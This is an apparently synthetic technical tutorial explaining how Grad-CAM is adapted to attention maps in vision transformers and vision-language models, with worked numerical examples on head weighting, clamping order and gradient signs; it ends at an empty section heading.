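# Applying Grad-CAM to Attention Maps in Vision Transformers and Vision-Language Models

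## Background: Grad-CAM, image tokens and attention maps

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, explains the output of a neural network that processes images by producing a heatmap of the regions that increased a chosen output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional neural networks, the standard image models of the time. Many later image models, and many models that handle images together with text, are transformers, which cut the image into patches and pass information between them through a mechanism called attention. Transformers have no exact counterpart to the internal maps Grad-CAM relies on, so users substitute other internal quantities. One common substitute is the attention map, a table of weights that records how strongly each patch or word draws on every other.

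### The original method

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter, or channel, leaves behind a grid of numbers, its feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer of VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues examined, these grids have 14 × 14 cells. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $y^c$ for the network's raw score for class $c$ (its logit, before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities). The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score changes when that one value changes. Grad-CAM averages it over all $Z$ cells of the grid to get one weight per channel,

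$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the image.

A small Grad-CAM example has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid, with the cells listed in reading order. Channel 1 has activations (4, 0, 2, 0) and gradients (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4). Channel 2 has activations (0, 4, 4, 2) and gradients (−0.1, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2). Averaging each channel's gradients gives channel weights of 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum of the activations is (2, −1, 0, −0.5), and after the ReLU only the top left cell is nonzero, with the value 2. Shuffling a channel's gradients among its cells would not change the heatmap, because Grad-CAM uses only their average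 and takes all the spatial detail from the activations.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the features with a positive influence on the class, arguing that negative cells probably belong to other categories. Without the ReLU, their maps sometimes covered more than the target object and located it less well.

Grad-CAM assumes that each cell of the feature map corresponds to a place in the image, which convolution guarantees because it preserves the layout of its input. It also assumes that a channel represents roughly the same pattern in every cell, since otherwise a single weight for the whole grid would make little sense. Averaging the gradient over the grid is harmless if the network itself averages each feature map over the grid and feeds the averages to a linear classifier with weights $w^c_k$, because the gradient then equals $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell. In that case,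 Grad-CAM reproduces an older method, class activation mapping, up to a constant factor that disappears when the heatmap is rescaled. In other networks the gradient may vary from cell to cell, and the average is an approximation.

The score can be any differentiable output. Selvaraju and colleagues already mention the words of a caption and the answer to a question as examples.

### From pixels to tokens

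*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which treats image patches the way a language model treats words. An image of $H \times W$ pixels, cut into squares $P$ pixels wide, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For example, a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. To turn each patch into a token, the model flattens it into a list of numbers (16 × 16 × 3 = 768 for a colour image), multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length $D$, and adds a learned vector for the patch's position.

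The model adds one more token, [CLS], before the 196 patch tokens, making a sequence of 197. [CLS] starts as a learned vector that doesn't correspond to any patch, and the classifier uses only its final state. The patches follow in raster order, row by row from the top left, so patch 30 is in the third row and second column. Arranging 196 values in this order into 14 rows of 14 therefore recovers the image layout. The grid also limits the resolution of a heatmap. At the same image size, 32-pixel patches give only 7 × 7 cells, while a 384-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 24 × 24.

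Tokens in a ViT are tied less closely to image locations than features in a convolutional network are. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that convolution builds locality and two-dimensional neighbourhood structure into every layer, whereas attention in a ViT connects all positions at once and the model has to learn spatial relations. After a few layers, the token at position 30 carries information from many parts of the image, so a high value there does not by itself prove that the pixels of patch 30 mattered.

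### Queries, keys, values and the attention map

A transformer is a stack of layers, also called blocks. Each ViT layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which processes each token separately. The model adds each part's output to its input, and this running sum, called the residual stream, passes through the whole stack.

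Attention works with three vectors per token, each the product of the token and a learned matrix. The query expresses what the token looks for, the key what it offers for matching, and the value what it passes on. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the computation that ViTs took over. If the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d$ is the length of a key, then

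$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV.$$

In the attention map $A$, the entry $A_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight of token $j$'s value in the output for token $i$. For a ViT with 197 tokens, $A$ is a 197 × 197 matrix.

The softmax exponentiates the entries in each row and divides each result by the row's total, so every weight is positive and each row sums to one. For example, if a token's scaled dot products with three keys are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first dot product increases, the other two weights fall, even though their tokens haven't changed. In a convolutional feature map, by contrast, one cell's value can increase without lowering the others. The columns of an attention map don't have to sum to one, so a single token can receive a large weight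 in every row.

Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The base-sized ViT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention maps per image. The large one has 24 layers with 16 heads each, which gives 384 maps. In the base model, a token is a vector of 768 numbers, and each head works with vectors of 64. The layer joins the head outputs end to end, multiplies them by one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream.

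### Self-attention and cross-attention

So far the queries, keys and values have all come from one sequence. This is self-attention, and its map is square. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. Vaswani and colleagues used it for translation, with queries from the output sentence and keys and values from the source sentence. In vision-language models, the queries usually come from the text and the keys and values from the image. For a caption of 6 text tokens and an image of 577 tokens (24 × 24 patches and [CLS]), the map is 6 × 577. Each row shows how one text token's attention is distributed over the image tokens, and sums to one. Some publications transpose the matrix. *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* (2023), for example, describes the same kind of map as patches by words.

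Self-attention in text generators has a causal mask, which sets the dot products with later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

### How vision-language models bring image and text together

Where in the model the text meets the image determines which attention maps exist at all.

CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), has separate encoders for images and text, trained so that matching pairs receive similar vectors. Their outputs are combined only at the end, in a cosine similarity between one image vector and one text vector, which is an image-text contrastive (ITC) score. No layer contains an attention weight between a word and a patch, so the text can influence a heatmap only through this score, whose gradient flows back into the image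 encoder. Some CLIP models have a convolutional image encoder, and the original Grad-CAM applies to those with little change.

ALBEF, described in *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju et al., 2021), adds a fusion stage. A 12-layer ViT encodes the image, a 6-layer transformer encodes the text, and another 6-layer transformer combines them, with cross-attention from text to image in every layer. A small classifier uses the final [CLS] token of the text sequence to compute the image-text matching (ITM) score, which predicts whether the image and text belong together. BLIP (Li, Li et al., 2022) has a similar design. It inserts a cross-attention layer between the self-attention and the feed-forward network of each text block, and computes the matching score from a special [Encode] token. The same network can also generate captions, using causal self-attention and the same cross-attention layers.

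Both models also compute an ITC score before fusion, so a user can use Grad-CAM to explain either stage. "Align before Fuse", the paper that introduced ALBEF, applies Grad-CAM to self-attention maps in the image encoder for the ITC score and to cross-attention maps in the fusion encoder for the ITM score.

A third design, used in models such as LLaVA (first released in 2023), places the image inside the language model's own sequence. A learned projection converts the image encoder's output into vectors that the language model processes alongside its word tokens, and the model generates its answer with ordinary causal self-attention. The weights from words to patches form a rectangular block of the larger square self-attention map, rather than a separate cross-attention map. Each row of the square map sums to one over all the tokens that position can attend to, including text, so the image's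 share may be small.

*BLIP-2* (2023) doesn't fit any of these types. It also ends in a language model, but a module called the Q-Former first extracts information from the image through cross-attention. Each row of the cross-attention maps corresponds to one of the Q-Former's own query vectors. A question can influence these queries through self-attention, but its words don't have their own rows of attention over the patches.

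### Which tensor takes the place of the feature map

Transformers offer several candidates, which Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) catalogued in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* as part of an audit of 175 papers. The sizes below are for a base-sized ViT with 197 tokens and for a cross-attention block of the same width, with 6 text tokens and 577 image tokens.

| Tensor (array of numbers) | Self-attention block | Cross-attention block |
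|---|---|---|
| Normalized tokens before attention | 197 × 768 | 577 × 768 on the image side |
| Attention map, per head | 197 × 197 | 6 × 577 |
| Head output, per head | 197 × 64 | 6 × 64 |
| Normalized tokens before the MLP | 197 × 768 | 6 × 768 |
| MLP output | 197 × 768 | 6 × 768 |
| Residual stream after the MLP | 197 × 768 | 6 × 768 |

Most of these hold one feature vector per token, and Grad-CAM carries over to them almost literally. The 768 (or 64) features play the part of channels and the patch tokens that of grid cells. With $F_{ik}$ for feature $k$ of patch token $i$,

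$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F_{ik}}, \qquad L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k F_{ik}\Big),$$

and the 196 values of $L$ go back into the 14 × 14 grid. This is token-feature Grad-CAM. The widely used software library pytorch-grad-cam offers it, taking the normalized tokens before attention as its feature map.

Applying Grad-CAM to ViT tokens raises two problems that the original method avoids. First, the classifier in a standard ViT uses only the final [CLS] token, so the final patch tokens do not affect the score, their gradients are zero, and the heatmap is blank. Tokens taken before the last layer's attention step avoid this because [CLS] still attends to them. Second, token features can be negative. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to rectified feature maps, which contain no negative values, so a positive cell meant that increasing the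 feature would raise the score. With tokens, a weight of −0.5 and a feature of −2 multiply to +1, which passes the ReLU even though increasing that feature would lower the score.

Attention-map Grad-CAM uses the attention weights instead. The nearest equivalent of a feature channel is the attention head, of which a base-sized layer has 12, and the spatial axis is the set of columns that belong to patches. To explain a classifier, one can take the [CLS] row of each head, which holds one weight per patch, combine it with the gradients of the score with respect to the attention weights, and merge the heads into one heatmap. Attention weights are never negative, so the sign problem of token features does not arise.

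Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, argue against using attention weights alone as an explanation. The weights come only from queries and keys, so they leave out the values, the MLPs and the rest of the network. Raw attention is also the same whichever class is being explained. Gradients address part of this objection because they depend on the chosen score and on everything between the attention map and the output. But they describe only the effect of small changes, and a map from one layer still omits the other layers.

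The case for attention maps is much stronger in a fusion encoder, as the right-hand column of the table shows. For each text token, cross-attention computes a weighted sum of the image tokens' values. This sum removes the image axis, so reordering the image tokens (keys and values together) doesn't change the output. The output has 6 rows, one for each text token, and they can't be arranged into a picture. They still contain information from the image, but a position in the array no longer corresponds to a position in the image. Wall and colleagues note that only two tensors in the block keep an image axis, namely the image tokens that enter it and the attention map. Only the attention map also has a word axis, which lets a user draw separate heatmaps for "dog" and "grass" from the same caption. Li and colleagues published such word-by-word maps for ALBEF, for attributes and relationships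 as well as objects.

### The choices that define a heatmap

"Grad-CAM on a ViT" can therefore refer to many different computations. Twelve layers, six tensors and two ways of averaging the gradients already give 144 variants for a single base-sized model. Wall and colleagues used many of these variants to draw maps for the same class on one photograph of a terrier. Some maps centred on the dog, others on its surroundings, and some looked almost like the negative of the expected map. One photograph is not enough to determine which variant is best.

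For attention maps the general form is

$$m_j = \mathcal{R}\left(\left\{A^{(l,h)}_{qj},\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(l,h)}}\right\}_{h}\right), \qquad j \in \mathcal{K},$$

where $m_j$ is the heat assigned to token $j$, $l$ is the layer and $h$ runs over the heads. The user has to settle each of the other symbols too. The rule $\mathcal{R}$ fixes whether each attention weight meets its own gradient or a whole head receives one averaged weight, where negative values become zero, and how the heads merge. Next come the target score $y$ and the query token $q$, which are closely linked, since a score that a model reads from one token may leave the rows of other tokens without any gradient. The key-token set $\mathcal{K}$ decides which columns count as image and how they return to a grid. Then there is the layer $l$, or some way of combining several layers. In a model that writes text, the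 user faces the choice of score and query token afresh for every word of the answer.

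## Weighting attention by gradients and combining heads

The rule $\mathcal{R}$ turns two arrays, the attention weights and their gradients, into one number per patch. What that number measures follows from the arithmetic of a single head. For query token $q$, the head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors,

$$o_q=\sum_i A_{qi}\,v_i .$$

In that layer, the weight $A_{qi}$ affects the score $y$ only through $o_q$, so the chain rule gives

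$$G_{qi}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{qi}}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial o_q}\cdot v_i .$$

The vector $\partial y/\partial o_q$ is the same for every token $i$ and summarizes everything the network does after this head. The gradient for token $i$ is large when the token's value vector points in a direction that would raise the score.

Suppose a head has two-dimensional value vectors, $\partial y/\partial o_q=(2,-1)$, and four patches have the values (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The gradient of $y$ with respect to each attention weight is the dot product of $\partial y/\partial o_q$ and that patch's value, which gives 4, −2, −1 and −1. If the attention weights are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, then attention times gradient is 2.4, −0.4, −0.1 and −0.1.

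The term $A_{qi}v_i$ is the part of the head's output that comes from token $i$, so the product $A_{qi}G_{qi}$ estimates, to first order, how much the score would fall without that term.

Multiplying attention weights by their gradients partly answers the objection that attention weights ignore the values. A token with an attention weight of 0.9 and a value close to zero would be the brightest spot in a map of raw attention, but its weight multiplied by the gradient is close to zero. The answer is only partial because the product covers only one route from the token to the score, and the token also affects the score through other heads, other layers and the residual stream.

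The estimate is also local, since a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose that a head's output is a single number, that the score is its hyperbolic tangent, and that two patches each have an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 3. The output is 3 and the score is about 0.995. The slope there is only about 0.01, so each patch gets a product of about 0.015. Deleting one patch's term would lower the output to 1.5 and the score to about 0.905, a drop of about 0.09, which is six times the estimate. Deleting both would lower the score to zero, although the two products add up to only 0.03. Small products therefore don't show that the patches are unimportant when the model is very sure of its answer.

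### What the softmax leaves undetermined

The softmax can't delete a term from the sum. If the first of those two patches lost all its attention, the second would receive it, and the output would stay at 3 because both patches have that value.

More generally, each row sums to one, so any change $\delta_i$ in a row's weights must satisfy $\sum_i\delta_i=0$. To first order the score then changes by $\sum_i G_i\delta_i$. Adding the same constant $c$ to every gradient in the row makes no difference to this prediction:

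$$\sum_i (G_i+c)\,\delta_i=\sum_i G_i\,\delta_i+c\sum_i\delta_i=\sum_i G_i\,\delta_i .$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every gradient in a row changes the heatmap, because $A_i(G_i+c)$ differs from $A_iG_i$ by $cA_i$. But only the differences between gradients in a row describe changes the attention mechanism could make.

Such a constant can come from an ordinary part of the network. Many transformers add a learned bias vector $b$ to every value. Because the weights sum to one, $b$ passes through the head unchanged:

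$$\sum_i A_i(v_i+b)=\sum_i A_iv_i+b .$$

A programmer could therefore remove $b$ from the values and add it after the head without changing the network's output for any image. The gradients with respect to the attention weights would differ from the original ones by the constant $b\cdot\partial y/\partial o_q$, so two networks that compute the same function can produce different heatmaps.

In the two-number example, adding (1, 0) to every value changes the gradients from (4, −2, −1, −1) to (6, 0, 1, 1). Attention times gradient changes from (2.4, −0.4, −0.1, −0.1) to (3.6, 0, 0.1, 0.1). Clamping therefore sets patches 3 and 4 to zero before the change but leaves them slightly positive after it. Moving 0.01 of attention from patch 2 to patch 1 raises the score by about 0.06 in both cases.

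One way to remove the ambiguity is to differentiate with respect to the scaled dot products $s_i$ that enter the softmax. This gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_i}=A_i\Big(G_i-\sum_j A_jG_j\Big),$$

which is the same for both versions of the network: 1.32, −0.76, −0.28 and −0.28. The sum in the brackets is the attention-weighted average of the row's gradients, here 1.8 before the change and 3.8 after it, and subtracting it cancels any constant.

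This quantity also has a drawback. If a head gives one patch nearly all its attention, the patch's gradient nearly equals the row's weighted average, so the result is close to zero however much the score depends on that patch. The version after the softmax is also the usual one, and the only kind of attention map that Wall and colleagues catalogue. In that version, the boundary between positive and negative heat depends partly on how the network stores its biases.

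### One weight per head

The closest analogue of the original method, pooled head weighting, treats each head as a channel. Chefer and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline against which to compare their own method, and an appendix gives most of the recipe. They take the attention maps of the last layer, keep the [CLS] row of each head, drop the [CLS] column, and reshape what remains into the patch grid. For a base-sized ViT this yields 12 maps of 14 × 14 cells. Applying the standard formula to them gives

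$$w_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}G^{(h)}_{qi},\qquad L_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h w_h\,A^{(h)}_{qi}\Big),$$

with [CLS] as the query token $q$ and the sums over $i$ running over patches only.

Wall and colleagues call this baseline a heuristic and list it among the methods that leave the handling of heads unclear. That description is fair for the main text of Chefer and colleagues' paper, which mentions only the last attention layer's [CLS] token as the feature map. The appendix specifies that heads are channels, but not which gradients are averaged or where negative values are set to zero. The formula above therefore assumes that Chefer and colleagues left those steps of Grad-CAM unchanged.

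In the last layer, only the [CLS] row affects the class score, so all other rows have zero gradients. Averaging over all 197 rows would therefore divide every head's weight by 197, which rescaling the heatmap would undo. Including the [CLS] column in the average could change the heatmap even after rescaling, because that column's gradient may be large in one head and small in another. Anyone who wants to reproduce the baseline exactly can check the code that Chefer and colleagues released.

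Pooling suits a convolutional channel, which responds to roughly the same pattern in every cell, better than an attention head, where the gradient varies with each token's value. Averaging the formula for $G_{qi}$ over the patches gives

$$w_h=\frac{\partial y}{\partial o^{(h)}_q}\cdot\bar v^{(h)},$$

where $\bar v^{(h)}$ is the plain average of the patches' values. The values enter only through this average. Within one head, the pooled map has exactly the shape of raw attention, and the gradient merely decides how much the head counts. The objection about ignored values therefore applies to pooled maps almost in full.

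The maps for two classes therefore also differ only in 12 numbers, one per head, which is enough to make them visibly different. Chefer and colleagues report that Grad-CAM was the only one of their baselines whose maps changed with the class, although they found the maps unconvincing. In their benchmarks, it located objects less well than raw attention from the same layer.

The softmax constraint is a more serious problem for pooling than for entrywise weighting. Each gradient in a row is the row's mean plus a deviation. The deviations alone determine the effect of moving attention from one patch to another, but pooling discards them and keeps the mean, the part that a constant $c$ can shift. If the row also contains non-patch tokens, such as [CLS], attention can move between them and the patches. The effect then depends on the difference between the patches' mean gradient and the other token's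 gradient, which pooling doesn't compute either.

A possible defence is that $w_h$ shows whether an average message through this head would raise the score, provided that a value of zero is a sensible stand-in for "no message". But this interpretation depends on where the biases are in the network, and they could be moved without changing its predictions.

Errors in the sign of $w_h$ would be especially visible. Chefer and colleagues noticed that their Grad-CAM baseline often highlighted evidence for the opposite sentiment in movie reviews classified with the language model BERT. A head weight with the wrong sign could cause this, although they did not investigate why it happened.

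### One weight per entry

Entrywise weighting multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient and omits the averaging step that characterizes Grad-CAM. It is still the usual form. Wall and colleagues examined seven attention-map methods in depth and cite six of them as applying gradients directly to attention entries.

An example with four patches and two heads shows how far apart pooled and entrywise heatmaps can be. The patches are the only tokens in the row. Head 1 is the head from the beginning of this section, and head 2 attends mainly to patch 4:

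| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 1, gradient | 4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Head 1, product | 2.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Head 2, gradient | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Head 2, product | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

From these numbers, four gradient-based rules and plain averaging of the attention maps give five different heatmaps:

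| Rule | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the heads' attention, no gradients | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Pooled head weighting | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Entrywise: multiply, clamp, average heads | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Entrywise: multiply, average heads, clamp | 1.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Average heads, multiply, clamp | 0.525 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.175 |

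Pooling places the peak at patch 4, while all three rules that multiply entry by entry place it at patch 1. The gradients of head 1 average to zero, so pooling removes that head, and the heatmap is just the attention of head 2, whose gradients average to 1. Yet head 1 contributes slightly more to the score, since its four products of attention and gradient add up to 1.8, against 1.6 for head 2. Pooling loses this contribution because it averages the gradients with equal weight on every patch, including those the head hardly attends to.

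The bias ambiguity can also move the peak of the pooled heatmap. If the network stored a bias in head 1's values that raised all four of the head's gradients by 2, the head's pooled weight would be 2 instead of zero, and the pooled heatmap would be (1.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8), with its peak at patch 1. The entrywise heatmap, clamped and then averaged, would become (1.8, 0.05, 0.25, 0.65), but the order of its patches would stay the same in this example.

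#### When to clamp

Within one head it makes no difference whether the program sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying or negative products to zero afterwards. Attention weights are never negative, so each product has the same sign as its gradient:

$$A_i\max(0,G_i)=\max(0,A_iG_i).$$

The identity fails for token features because they can be negative. It also fails in Chefer and colleagues' main method, which multiplies the gradient by a propagated relevance score that can be positive or negative.

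With several heads, the order of averaging and clamping matters. In the example, patch 2 lowers the score by 0.4 through head 1 and raises it by 0.1 through head 2. Averaging first gives a negative value, which the clamp sets to zero. Clamping first removes the −0.4 but keeps the 0.1, so the patch gets a small positive value in the heatmap even though it lowers the score overall.

To first order, the effects of the heads in a layer add up, so the average of the unclamped products is the layer's net estimate for each patch, up to a constant factor. Clamping inside each head instead measures only the support a patch receives from heads in which its contribution is positive. A user might prefer this to keep a specialized head's contribution visible when negative contributions from other heads would offset it.

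Clamping before averaging the heads leaves a background haze. Suppose that the products for an irrelevant patch are noise, independent across 12 heads and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the program clamps first, the patch receives an average heat of about $0.40\sigma$, and adding more heads doesn't reduce it. If the program averages first, the noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{12}$, and the average heat after clamping is only about $0.12\sigma$. Real heads are not independent, so the actual difference will be smaller, but clamping first will still leave more haze.

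Printed formulas don't always show whether clamping or averaging comes first. Chefer and colleagues write the combination of heads as $\mathbb{E}_h(\cdot)^+$, where $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the mean over heads and the plus sign stands for clamping. The plus sign could apply to either the contents of the brackets or their mean. Their later method, Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE, 2021), clamps before it averages.

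The order has a simpler effect with pooled weights because each head has a single weight. Clamping each head before combining them drops the negatively weighted heads entirely, whereas clamping afterwards lets those heads subtract from the heatmap. If head 1 had a pooled weight of −0.5 instead of zero, clamping afterwards would give (0, 0, 0.15, 0.55), and clamping each head first would leave head 2's attention unchanged at (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6).

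#### Why heads should not be averaged too early

The last row of the table averages the attention over heads, averages the gradients over heads, and only then multiplies. This breaks the pairing between each weight and its gradient. The loss has an exact form:

$$\bar A_i\,\bar G_i=\overline{A_iG_i}-\mathrm{Cov}_h(A_i,G_i),$$

where the bars are averages over heads and the covariance measures whether the heads that attend strongly to patch $i$ are also the ones with a high gradient there. At patch 1 they are. The mean product is 1.15, the covariance is 0.625, and the early average leaves 0.525.

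Averaging attention weights and gradients across heads before multiplying them can even erase a patch's contribution completely. For example, if one head gives a patch a weight of 0.8 with a gradient of 1, and another gives it a weight of 0 with a gradient of −1, the patch contributes 0.8 through the first head and nothing through the second. But the average gradient is zero, so the product of the averages is also zero. A program that saves only head-averaged attention maps can't recover this contribution later. For a single layer, summing or averaging the finished head maps gives the same heatmap after rescaling, because the results differ only by a constant factor.

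### Keeping or discarding negative gradients

Clamping is now common, but few papers examine it. In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) compare three treatments of gradients on a base-sized ViT: positive gradients, which are clamped; complete gradients, which keep their signs; and absolute gradients, which keep only their size. All three versions multiply attention by the gradients entry by entry, average over heads and then combine the layers as GAE does, so the resulting pictures reflect propagation through the whole network as well as the treatment of signs.

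In the four-patch example, before any propagation, complete gradients give heat values of (1.15, −0.15, 0.15, 0.55) and absolute gradients give (1.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.65). With absolute gradients, patch 2, which lowers the score overall, receives as much heat as patch 3, which raises it.

Complete gradients produced the most informative maps in the comparison for images with two classes. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, they gave the target animal positive values and the other animal negative values. Positive gradients alone, as used in GAE, left some heat on the other animal and more on the background.

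Images with only one class gave the opposite result. The map from complete gradients failed to cover the object, and for a snail it highlighted the place where the head meets the shell. Cui and colleagues suggest that all 1,000 class scores draw on the same region when there is only one object, so the negative part of the gradient has no interpretable direction. When they placed an image of another class next to the object, the map covered the object.

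Attention maps weighted by absolute gradients highlighted objects in both kinds of image but did not distinguish between the classes. Cui and colleagues interpret these maps as the encoder's attention with the influence of the classifier removed. This interpretation is too strong, because the size of each gradient still comes from differentiating a class logit. The maps show where attention has a large effect on that logit, whether positive or negative.

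Cui and colleagues also differentiated a contrast between two class scores instead of a single logit. In one case, the ViT had classified a photograph labelled "kite" in ImageNet as a bald eagle. The contrast map marked the bird's white head, the typical feature of a bald eagle, as evidence for "kite". When they inspected the training images, they found many bald eagles in the kite category. The heatmap led to a finding that others can check, which is rare in this literature. The change of score contributed at least as much to this finding as the retained negative gradients did.

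Most of the evidence is visual. The paper's one quantitative test compares complete gradients with GAE on 5,000 ImageNet validation images, each joined to a picture of a zebra. When Cui and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens first, the two methods performed about equally. When they masked the lowest-scoring tokens first, complete gradients did better, because the zebra's tokens had negative values and were masked early, which at first made the model more accurate on the original class. Every test image therefore contained a competing class, which is when complete gradients are expected to do well, so the result doesn't extend to ordinary photographs of one object.

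The signs also call for caution, because adding a constant to a row's gradients can turn small negative values positive. The border between supporting and opposing regions is therefore less firm than it looks on a red and blue map. Such a shift may remove faint blue areas in the background, though a strong contrast between two animals may well remain.

A companion paper, *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026), applies the same three treatments to models with cross-attention. One is DETR, an object detector in which each detection has its own query token. In DETR, absolute gradients isolated single objects, such as one of two cats, probably because choosing a query row already separates the detections, so the sign of the gradient is less needed to tell them apart.

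In the companion paper, Cui and colleagues also turned heatmaps into masks and scored them on 5,000 images from MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs with object outlines. With an automatic threshold set by Otsu's method, positive gradients reached an average precision of 11.6 and absolute gradients 8.0. With 0.3 times that threshold, absolute gradients scored 9.1 and positive gradients 8.9, so the ranking depended on the threshold. They preferred the lower threshold because its masks looked more like the original heatmaps, so the scores depend partly on visual judgement. The published scores don't include complete gradients.

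Positive gradients are the more practical default for single-object images, while complete gradients are worth trying when an image also contains an object from a clear competing class. Absolute gradients are useful for finding where attention affects the class score, whether it raises or lowers it.

### One head or all of them

Averaging over heads assumes that each head contributes something useful. Luo, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation from Off-the-shelf Vision-Language Models*, tested using a single head instead. Their method, PnP-OVSS, outlines objects from class names alone, without training on outlines. It gives BLIP an image and a prompt listing the classes, takes each class name's cross-attention row from one head of one layer, and applies clamped entrywise weighting with gradients from image-text matching. Further steps enlarge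 and smooth the resulting mask.

The sign of their formula is worth checking before reuse, because the formula and the accompanying text disagree. As printed, the formula keeps the positive part of the gradient of the matching loss. Since the loss falls as the match improves, that part would mark attention that counts against the match. The text describes attention that supports the match, which requires the gradient of the matching score or of the negative loss. They may simply be using "loss" loosely, as Cui and colleagues do when they call the class logit a loss.

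Luo and colleagues used random search to choose the head, the layer and the threshold that turns a heatmap into a mask. For BLIP, the search covered 12 layers, 12 heads and thresholds between 0.05 and 0.5. To score a setting without human outlines, they blacked out everything outside the predicted mask and gave the result to CLIP. The setting earned a point whenever CLIP assigned the class name a higher probability for the masked image than for a completely black one. The search requires the classes present in each image, but not their locations.

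CLIP's probability in this test is a softmax over only the classes present in the image. An image with a single class has a probability of 1 whatever the mask, so it can never add a point under the published formula, and the search result depends only on images with several classes. The best setting for BLIP was layer 8, head 10, with a threshold of 0.15. For BridgeTower, another vision-language model with cross-attention, it was layer 2, head 8, so the best head number in one model isn't necessarily the best in another.

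Luo and colleagues then measured how much the choice mattered, using human outlines from the COCO Object dataset. The measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes and given in percent. The results for layer 8 were:

| Attention used in layer 8 of BLIP | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Average over all 12 heads | 25.2 |
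| Head 10 | 32.3 |
| Head 4 | 29.8 |
| Head 5 | 26.2 |
| Head 7 | 12.8 |
| Each of the other eight heads | 2.0 to 12.4 |

Three of the 12 heads scored higher than the averaged map, and nine scored far lower. The mean single-head score is about 12.4, roughly half the score of the averaged map. Picking a head at random will therefore usually give a worse result than averaging, but a user who can search for a good head may gain about seven points.

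The choice of head also seems to matter more than the gradient weighting. In separate tests with the head and layer fixed, multiplying by gradients raised the mIoU of BLIP's attention map from 13.1 to 14.4 on COCO Stuff and from 18.2 to 20.2 on Pascal Context. These gains are much smaller than the 30-point spread between heads, though the two aren't directly comparable because the gains were measured on other datasets, at a higher image resolution and without the later processing steps. Gradients also changed the shape of the masks. Raw attention tended to spill beyond the object, whereas the weighted map shrank to the object's most distinctive part, such as an elephant's head.

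Luo and colleagues compared the 12 layers using head-averaged maps, which scored between 0.8 and 25.2, and compared individual heads only within layer 8. They conclude that this search found the best combination of layer and head, but a head in another layer might do better.

The scores also measure agreement with human outlines, so the best head in this test is the one whose map most closely resembles an object mask. It isn't necessarily the head that most affects BLIP's matching score. A heatmap restricted to head 10 omits the contributions of the other 11 heads, some of which may have changed the matching score considerably. The same caution applies to the few heads that researchers have singled out for localization in larger, text-generating models.

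The choice between one head and all heads should therefore depend on what the heatmap is for. A single head, selected using other images, can work better for outlining an object. Averaging the entrywise products over all heads before clamping is easier to justify when explaining a score, because the result estimates the layer's net effect.

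## Choosing the target score and the query token

The target score $y$ determines which output the heatmap explains, and the query token $q$ determines which token's attention to the image it shows. Differentiating the score for "cat" instead of "dog" changes the gradients but not the attention weights. Choosing another query token selects a different row of the attention map, which changes both.

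### Class scores with and without competition

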